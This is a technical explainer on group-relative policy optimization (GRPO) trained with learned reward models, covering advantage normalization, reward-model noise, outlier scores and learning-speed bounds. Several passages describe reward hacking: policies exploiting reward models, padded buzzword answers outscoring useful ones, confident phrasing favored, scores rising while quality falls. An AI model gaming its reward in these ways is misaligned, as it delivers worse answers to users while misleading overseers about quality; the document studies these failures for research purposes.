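# Group-relative policy optimization with learned reward models

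## How group-relative training works and what a learned reward model supplies

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a language model for mathematics, introduced the method.

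In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. No such program exists for a short story or for advice to a patient, so developers use a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score substitutes for human judgment. GRPO can use either kind of score without changing its formulas, but the scores behave quite differently, and that difference causes much of what goes wrong in group-relative training on preferences.

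### One training step

The model under training is the policy, a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. A step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes G answers to each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the company's later reasoning model, used 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 512 per step. The verifier or reward model then gives every answer a score, r₁ to r_G, and GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

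Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The advantage is a signed weight on the answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate that one small update, for a single answer considered alone, changes the answer's log-probability by roughly η · Aᵢ · ‖∇ log π(yᵢ|x)‖², where η is the step size, Aᵢ is the advantage, and the last factor is the squared length of a gradient. The step size and the squared length can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage alone determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

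GRPO uses the group's mean score as its baseline, so it doesn't need the separate value model used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which it descends. The value model estimates how well an answer will turn out, and PPO compares the actual score with that estimate. This model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word), while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

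Two safeguards limit how far the policy moves. The first, clipping, matters when a trainer makes several updates from one batch of answers, since the policy then differs from the older version that wrote them. Let ρᵢ be the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under that older version. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL

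where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and an answer with a negative advantage loses nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per round of sampling, which leaves the ratio at one and the clip with nothing to do. *DeepSeek-R1* split 8,192 answers into 16 smaller batches and, in one stage, set ε to 10. At that setting the lower limit is −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach.

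The other safeguard is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a coefficient β. GRPO estimates the divergence as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.31 when the policy's is half the reference model's, and 0.19 when it is double. PPO as commonly used for language models subtracts the penalty from the score, but GRPO puts it directly in the training objective, so the advantage depends on the scores alone. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* let the policy move much more freely by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the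 reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### The same group with and without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced two side effects to divisions in GRPO. Dividing by the group standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers score nearly alike. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each answer, which means that a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, and its advantage is simply

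Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group

In mathematics tests that used a verifier rather than a reward model, this kept answers, especially wrong ones, from growing needlessly long.

Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3. Their mean is 2.0, and their deviations from it are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. The squared deviations average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Answer | Score | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
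|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| B | 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| C | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 1.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

Both methods reinforce A and B and suppress C and D, in the same proportions. Adding 5 to all four scores changes neither method's advantages. Doubling the scores doubles the Dr. GRPO advantages but leaves GRPO's unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) states the general rule that GRPO's advantages stay the same when every score is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. This also applies when the gaps between scores shrink. If the four scores were 2.07, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.93, Dr. GRPO would give A an advantage of only 0.07, but GRPO would still give it 1.4, even if gaps that small were mostly noise.

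Dr. GRPO's advantage is similar to that of an earlier estimator, RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"), which compares each answer's score with the mean score of the *other* answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantage equals Dr. GRPO's multiplied by the constant factor G/(G − 1). For answer A, the other three scores average 1.77, so RLOO gives an advantage of 0.93, which is four thirds of Dr. GRPO's 0.7.

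### Training a reward model on preferences

A preference dataset consists of prompts, two answers to each, and a record of which answer an annotator (a person or another model) preferred. For the helpfulness part of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner.

The network that learns from these pairs is usually a language model with a different ending. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, removed the layer that produces probabilities over the next token and trained the model to output a single number. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

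P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The scores in the table imply that people choose A over D about 80 percent of the time and B over C about 55 percent of the time. The loss for one pair is −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). For A and D, the loss is 0.22 if the annotator chooses A and 1.62 if the annotator chooses D, in which case the update pushes the two scores toward each other.

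Only a difference of scores appears in this loss. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and add it to every score for that prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss is the same for every possible c. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) observe in *Poolwise* that the ranking of a prompt's answers and the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly are also the same. The training objective therefore gives no reason to think that an answer scoring 2.7 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1.3 on another. InstructGPT's developers dealt with part of this by adding one constant to the reward model so that answers written by their annotators scored zero on average, but a single constant cannot correct an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

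If every score in a group includes the same offset c(x), subtracting the group mean removes it, because the mean includes it too. The offset doesn't affect the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* noted that a reward model trained on comparisons suits an algorithm that makes comparisons, and this seems to be the best theoretical reason for pairing the two.

The loss leaves the offset free, but the offset can still hold some information about which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to pick the best 30 percent of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. Human ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and fell most for a model trained only on pairs.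 The information in the offset is therefore useful for filtering data, but GRPO loses little by discarding it because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

Bradley-Terry training gives the gaps between scores a meaning, as log-odds of preference, so doubling every score would change the loss. In practice, reward models still differ in how widely they spread their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) normalized the scores in their experiments for this reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A Dr. GRPO user who swaps one reward model for another may therefore change the size of the updates unintentionally.

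### What changes when the verifier goes

A verifier typically returns 1 or 0. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an elegant correct solution gets the same advantage as a clumsy one. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the standard deviation of such scores as a measure of disagreement, largest at an even split and zero when the answers agree. Agreement is common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model in groups of eight, and 57 percent of the groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

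Reward models produce continuous scores, and different texts almost never receive exactly the same one. Almost every group therefore produces nonzero advantages, even when a careful reader would find no difference in quality between the answers. This provides a graded signal where a verifier would supply none, but the algorithm has no built-in way to detect a tie.

Verifiers and reward models also make different errors. A verifier may, for example, reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, while a reward model's errors tend to depend on writing style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark RM-Bench isolates this effect by rewriting each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In its easy comparisons the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the worse answer does.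 A reward model that favors length or formatting does well on the easy set and badly on the hard one.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found such errors in five reward models, including the top model on a major benchmark. Prefixing correct answers with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. To study length, they compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics question with a concise correct answer (about 170 words) and a wordy correct one (about 480). An older reward model favored the wordy version. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

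Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so it cancels a reward model's error when the model overrates every answer to a prompt equally. Errors that differ between answers remain in the advantages. For example, if the reward model overrates only the confident answers in a group that also contains hedged ones, the policy learns to sound confident.

Finally, a reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it has to score. An answer matcher works equally well throughout training, but a reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, and the policy gradually stops writing like that model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) measured the decline in a controlled setting. A large preference model stood in for human raters, and a smaller one, trained on its labels, guided the policy.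 The smaller model agreed with the larger one less often as training moved the policy away from the original data. Razin and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes.

This is also the usual argument for the KL penalty. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier's accuracy isn't limited to such a region, so the paper drops the penalty. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends further checks during training, such as watching for answers that score unusually high but have weak independent support.

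It is less clear how quickly accuracy decays. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a learned judge's scores stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. But the runs lasted only 100 steps and used questions with an answer key, which are an easier test than open-ended writing. Over longer runs against preference models, the known risk is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

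### From reward models to verifiers

The original *DeepSeekMath* experiments with GRPO used a trained reward model to score answers, either once at the end or after each reasoning step. GRPO became known as a method for checkable answers later. The reward model was trained on rule-based judgments of correctness rather than human preferences, so it was a learned substitute for a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* also tested retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, because an old reward model might no longer be adequate for supervising an improved policy.

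*DeepSeek-R1* did more than any other work to associate the method with verifiers. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and relied on answer checks and test cases instead. They still used reward model scores for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that verifiable rewards are now standard, but that preference models remain valuable where no program can check quality. In their experiments on clinical counseling and creative writing, they train with Bradley-Terry reward models and groups of 16, and subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

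## Dividing by the group's standard deviation when scores are noisy

GRPO's advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A verifier's scores of 1 and 0 are either equal or a full point apart, but a reward model can score a whole group within a tenth of a point. Its errors may then be larger than any real difference in quality, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges both by the same factor.

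### Equal advantages from unequal gaps

One group of three answers has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have a mean of 0.5.

| Scores | Group standard deviation | Dr. GRPO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.408 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 implies that annotators would choose the best answer over the worst one 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.1 implies 52.5 percent. GRPO gives the best answer the same advantage in both groups.

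This holds for groups of any size. Write m for the group mean and σ for the group standard deviation. The squared deviations from the mean add up to Gσ², by the definition of σ, so

Σ Aᵢ² = Σ (rᵢ − m)² / σ² = Gσ² / σ² = G

whenever the scores are not all identical. In the example, 1.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 3. The corresponding total for Dr. GRPO is Gσ², which is 0.5 for the first group and 0.005 for the second. Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, as does the code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with noisy test results. The total is then G − 1, still a constant.

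The size of the update can vary even when the total is constant, because the parameter change also depends on the answers' gradients. The advantages sum to zero, so whatever the gradients have in common cancels. Near-duplicate answers have similar gradients, so they move the policy less than their advantages suggest, but the update doesn't vanish. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six equal bins by reward variance and measured the gradients. Prompts with more variance produced larger gradients, but the gradients were still substantial in the bin where the variance was close to zero and the rewards held almost no information.

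### How much of the advantage is quality

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use this model to analyze GRPO with Bradley-Terry reward models. Let s be the standard deviation of quality among the answers to a prompt and n the standard deviation of the errors, and assume that the errors are independent of quality. Then

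variance of the score = s² + n²

covariance of score and quality = s²

correlation of score and quality = s² / ( s · √(s² + n²) ) = s / √(s² + n²)

Within a group, the advantage is the score minus one number and divided by another, positive number. Neither step changes a correlation, so the formula also gives the correlation between advantage and quality. (In a small group the actual figure will scatter around it.)

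With errors of n = 0.3, the result depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality:

| | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of advantage with quality | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Share of squared advantages due to error | 8% | 90% |
| Typical error in a GRPO advantage | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Typical error in a Dr. GRPO advantage | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If quality and error are both normally distributed, the scores rank two random answers correctly 91 percent of the time at s = 1 and 60 percent at s = 0.1.

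Dr. GRPO has the same correlations as GRPO because it gives the answers the same order and relative spacing. Leaving out the division makes the advantages on a noisy prompt smaller, so the prompt counts for less in a batch alongside prompts with clearer differences, but it doesn't make those advantages more accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Removing it worked better in their own comparison.

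In a group of two answers, the smallest possible, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1. Suppose one answer is better by 0.1 and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The better answer scores higher 59 percent of the time, so its advantage averages 0.19, whereas without noise it would always be 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* makes the general point that averaging noisy advantages does not give the same result as averaging the noisy scores first and then normalizing. The average advantage still has the right sign, but because each advantage is either +1 or −1, a trainer needs many such pairs to distinguish an average of 0.19 from noise.

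Training tends to push prompts from the left column of the table toward the right one. Reinforcing high-scoring answers makes them more common, so the answers in later groups are more alike and s shrinks. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a reward model, its average number of distinct answers on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

The errors may shrink too, because a reward model usually gives similar texts similar scores. The correlation weakens only if s falls faster than n. That seems likely when the remaining differences are mostly in style, which reward models often score incorrectly. Checking this would require a trusted quality score for every sampled answer, and developers use a reward model because they don't have such scores.

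### The RAGEN-2 bound

*RAGEN-2* is mainly about language-model agents that solve puzzles, search the web or shop online, but one of its appendices contains a general result on GRPO's division. Let V be the variance of a prompt's scores over everything the policy might write. The gradient that GRPO estimates from G answers differs from the one it would get from infinitely many, and *RAGEN-2* proves a lower limit on the average squared difference:

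mean squared error of the gradient ≥ (1/G) · (n² / V) · E‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²

Dividing a score by √V also divides its error by √V, so the error's variance becomes n²/V. The error multiplies the answer's gradient, and because it is random with mean zero, nothing else in the formula can cancel it. Averaging over G answers divides its contribution to the variance of the gradient estimate by G. If the errors and gradient lengths stay the same, halving the variance of the scores doubles this floor on the estimate's variance.

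However, the floor is bounded, because V includes the error variance (V = s² + n²) and so the ratio n²/V never exceeds 1. With n = 0.3, the ratio rises about elevenfold, from 0.08 at s = 1 to 0.90 at s = 0.1. Without the division, the same proof gives a floor proportional to n² alone.

The result assumes that the error averages zero for every answer and has the same variance for all answers to a prompt, and that the answers are independent draws. The proof also uses the true mean and variance of the policy's scores. GRPO estimates both from the group, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *REINFORCE++* that this biases the advantage, because the same few scores determine its numerator and denominator.

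The assumption of zero-mean error is the hardest to satisfy with a reward model. Most reward models are deterministic, so they always give the same text the same score. Read literally, n is then zero, and the bound only guarantees that the squared error is at least zero. Applying the bound requires treating the error as a random draw, for example over the reward models that different samples of annotators would have produced. The correlation formula is less demanding because it only requires errors that vary from answer to answer and are unrelated to quality. The experiments in *RAGEN-2* don't resolve this for reward models, because they use rewards from the tasks themselves.

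The same appendix material gives an upper bound of √G · √V / n on the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for one prompt. This bound is loose because V includes the noise, which keeps the bound from falling below √G. The proof also works with s in place of √V, since only the quality part of the score contributes to the expected gradient, and the bound becomes √G · s / n. For a group of eight and n = 0.3, this is 9.4 at s = 1 and 0.94 at s = 0.1. Raising the bound at s = 0.1 to 9.4 would take 800 answers to a single prompt. Dividing by a fixed √V scales signal and noise equally, so it doesn't change these figures.

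The noise's long-run effect depends on whether it is random or consistently pushes in one direction. *RAGEN-2* shows that updates with no consistent direction move the parameters like a random walk, whose squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 400 steps of equal size, the typical distance is 20 step lengths, compared with 400 for a bias that pushes the same way every time. Random error therefore mostly wastes training, but a small, steady bias in the reward model, which the division enlarges on every prompt with similar answers, can change the policy's behavior.

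In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image models with learned scorers that gave nearly identical scores to similar pictures. The scores kept rising, but the pictures drifted steadily, becoming oversaturated under one scorer and unnaturally dark under another. The paper attributes this to an "illusory advantage" created by dividing tiny gaps between scores by a tiny standard deviation. That explanation fits the arithmetic, but random noise alone would not darken every picture, so the scorers must also have had a consistent bias. Because the proposed remedy changes the scores and keeps the division, it is hard to say how much of the damage the division caused. The evidence also comes from images, and images sampled for one prompt may resemble each other more than texts do.

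### One spurious high score

When all the answers to a prompt score nearly alike, the standard deviation σ approaches zero and 1/σ grows without limit, but the advantage stays bounded because its numerator shrinks as well. The squared advantages in a group of G answers sum to G, so no advantage can exceed √G, and the exact maximum is slightly lower. Hu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they warn that the advantage "explodes" in this case.

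Suppose one answer scores d above the group mean. The deviations of the other G − 1 answers must then add up to −d. Their squares are smallest in total when the deviations are all equal, at −d/(G − 1) each, so

Gσ² ≥ d² + d²/(G − 1) = d² · G/(G − 1)

which gives σ ≥ d/√(G − 1), and therefore

largest possible advantage = d/σ ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit for a group of G answers is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight, 3.87 for sixteen and 7.94 for sixty-four. An answer reaches it when all the others have the same score. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which one answer scores M and the rest score zero. The outlier gets √(G − 1) and each of the others gets −1/√(G − 1), whether M is a hundredth of a point or a hundred points.

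The division thus limits how strongly an absurd score can affect the policy, but the score still distorts the advantages of the other answers in the group. Suppose the reward model had wrongly given a score of 9.3 to D, the worst of the four earlier answers, which scored 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3. The mean would rise from 2.0 to 4.0 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 3.07. D's advantage would go from −1.4 to +1.72, just under the limit, while that of A, the best answer, would fall from +1.4 to −0.42. The gap between the advantages of A and C would shrink from 1.6 to 0.26, so the policy would also learn much less about which of the sensible answers is better.

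*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar case with text. The prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. A useful answer scores 8, and a long one with bold formatting and repeated buzzwords scores 20. The mean of the four scores is 9, so the padded answer receives an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one −0.15. Without the padded answer, the mean would have been 5.3, well below the useful answer's score.

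Dr. GRPO would not help here. It gives the same two answers advantages of +11 and −1, so the error has the same sign, and the padded answer now outweighs ordinary groups elsewhere in the batch. Dropping the division makes sense when noise affects closely matched answers, but outliers are a reason to keep some limit on scale.

### When a verifier's groups fall silent

With right-or-wrong rewards, the group standard deviation can take only a few values. If k of G answers are correct, it is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, this lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items, gives this figure.

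A group is silent, meaning it produces no update, when its answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt and G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the chance is under 1 percent at p = 0.5 and 66 percent at p = 0.95. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent. Silent groups waste computation, so the method DAPO discards them. But they also make updates rare on prompts that the policy has mastered.

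Reward model scores almost never tie, so ties rarely set a whole group's advantages to zero. The squared advantages add up to the group size, G, on nearly every prompt at every stage of training, and a filter for groups with a standard deviation of exactly zero would remove almost nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small differences in finely graded rewards even when the rewards come from people. In *Many Right Answers*, one version of the reward is the share of survey responders who named a recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that one of 40 responders named, and the other lists contain no named items, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on a different model with an added length control trained normally,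 and *Many Right Answers* describes the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

### Guards and their limits

The most common safeguard, adding a small constant ε to the denominator, prevents division by zero but does nothing about noise. The constant is often one millionth, as in the code behind *An Imperfect Verifier*. Adding it multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + ε), where σ is the group's standard deviation, so advantages fade only once σ is about as small as ε. *Expand and Prune* (2025), which found that the scores of generated images often cluster around the group mean, uses this factor to argue that advantages fade as the spread shrinks. But for the scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, a constant of one millionth changes the advantages by less than a hundredth of one percent.

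A floor on the denominator is a stronger version:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / max(c, σ)

Groups with a standard deviation above c get ordinary GRPO advantages. Groups below c get Dr. GRPO's advantages divided by c, which shrink as the gaps between scores shrink. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) sets c to 1 when training models to read charts. With that floor, the two groups of three in the first table would get top advantages of 0.5 and 0.05 instead of 1.22 each.

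*Chart-RVR* builds its reward from programmed checks with known maximum scores, so its developers could tell what a standard deviation of 1 meant. Reward models differ in scale. A floor of 1 switches normalization off everywhere if a model's groups typically have a standard deviation of 0.2, but hardly ever applies if the typical value is 5. The right floor also depends on the size of the model's errors. With n = 0.3, noise alone gives a group of equally good answers a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a floor of 0.3 would leave those advantages at nearly full size. A floor of 0.6 would halve them, but their direction would still be random.

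Trainers can also skip prompts whose scores vary little. *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a set share of the total. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 17 to 38 percent. With a reward model, however, scoring errors also create variance. The filter would drop a group of good answers with small but real differences, and it would keep Pan and colleagues' group, whose standard deviation is above 6 because of one bad score.

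Outliers need a different safeguard, such as capping large advantages or reducing those of suspicious answers. Applying it after normalization doesn't correct the advantages of the other answers in the group. Tian and colleagues point out that the outlier has already raised the mean, so every other answer in their example keeps its advantage of −1/√(G − 1) no matter how much the outlier is downweighted. In the brief-tip example, cutting the padded answer's advantage to zero would leave the useful answer at −0.15. Even Pan and colleagues' own method, which shrinks the advantages of uncertain scores, subtracts the ordinary group mean and so leaves the useful answer with a negative advantage.

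A larger group reduces the effect of a single false score. The score shifts the group mean by its excess divided by G. The outlier's maximum advantage grows with the group, but GRPO averages over the group, so the outlier's weight in the update is at most √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.33 for eight answers and 0.12 for sixty-four. A larger group helps only if the false score is a rare accident. If the policy has learned to produce padded answers regularly, a larger group will contain more of them.

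## Score spread, learning speed and training with and without the division

Closely matched scores slow learning even when they contain no errors. If every answer the policy is likely to write gets almost the same score, preferring one over another gains little, so the updates shrink. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores their size. This is the main argument for keeping the division, and it is based on theory about a prompt's reward variance, V.

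### Why low reward variance slows learning

Suppose a trainer simply maximizes the expected score, with no division. For one prompt, the gradient is

∇E[r] = E[ (r − m) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

where m is the expected score. Subtracting m changes nothing, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ √V · √( E‖∇log π(y|x)‖² )

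If V is close to zero, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy and the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well. The time needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to

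(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by ten. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality. The bound holds for any language model that writes token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

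The bound doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them, which affect the variance. Another result from Razin and colleagues assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible answer. They show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, and some very inaccurate one makes it much faster. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and may order all the others wrongly. With 100 possible answers, it could order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 percent, and the policy would still learn to give the good answer in a time inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability.

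The best reward model for training also depends on the policy. If two reward models each single out a different good answer, each works well for policies that sometimes generate that answer, but learning is very slow for policies that almost never do. This result, too, assumes a tabular policy.

### Accuracy and variance in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with RLOO. ArmoRM, a strong reward model, supplied the gold score. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own answers. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the scores into a narrower range. The table gives the values for three of the five weaker models, the compressed model and ArmoRM, normalized to a common scale.

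| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Policy's own answers for half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Policy's own answers for none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In roughly the first two passes through the prompts, training on a weaker model even raised the gold score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gold score under the weaker models leveled off sooner and could fall.

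After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the gold score. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that rise, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and one of them, the squeezed model, was built to separate accuracy from variance. The other five rank in the same order by variance, by accuracy on the policy's answers and by rise in training score. The experiment shows that a perfect ranking is not enough, but it can't show how much variance matters among ordinarily trained reward models.

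A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, and policies from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in reward-model score but not in gold score. The bound on training time applies whether the spread in scores reflects quality or error, so a policy can quickly learn behavior that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

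### What the division can and cannot restore

GRPO divides each prompt's gradient by roughly √V, which cancels the √V in the inequality above and undoes any uniform compression of a group's scores.

Variance can also be low because good answers are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand scores far above the rest, which all score nearly the same. A group of 16 includes such an answer only 1.6 percent of the time. In the other groups, the division only enlarges the small differences among ordinary answers. More sampling or a better starting policy would help, but rescaling the scores would not.

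When the spread of scores shrinks by the same factor on every prompt, a higher learning rate would also compensate. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, note that the widely used optimizer AdamW already cancels most of the effect of any constant factor in the gradient. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation therefore matters mainly when the spread differs from prompt to prompt.

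### The division as a step size for each prompt

Ge and colleagues argue that prompts with different spreads need different step sizes. A long step can overshoot where the objective is strongly curved, because the gradient changes quickly there. A standard step size is 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature.

They analyze right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), and the curvature at the current policy is at most 4X² · p(1 − p), where X measures the size of the policy's input features. This alone would suggest dividing by the variance. But a step takes the policy to places where the curvature may be higher, and over the distance that one step can cover, the limit becomes

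L = 2.5X² · √(p(1 − p))

which is proportional to the standard deviation. With a learning rate of 1/(2.5X²), dividing the gradient by the standard deviation gives every prompt a step size of exactly 1/L.

The division multiplies the theoretical upper limit on the remaining gradient by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps. The division therefore tightens this limit when that average is below 0.4, which happens if success rates stay below 20 percent or above 80 percent. This compares two upper limits, so it doesn't prove that training with the division is faster in every run. The proof also assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, a log-linear policy, and updates on one prompt that don't affect the others. In a real run, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at first but became less so as training went on.

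Ge and colleagues drop the last assumption in a variant that samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as with uniform sampling and no division. This result supports taking short steps on strongly curved prompts, but not giving more total weight to prompts with little spread.

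A short 2025 version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported tests on synthetic tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The division improved stability and convergence, especially on harder problems with high reward variance. The 2026 paper gives detailed GSM8K results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs:

| Scaling of the centered scores | Easier problems | Harder problems |
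|---|---|---|
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% |
| One standard deviation for the batch | 96.1% | 85.3% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% |

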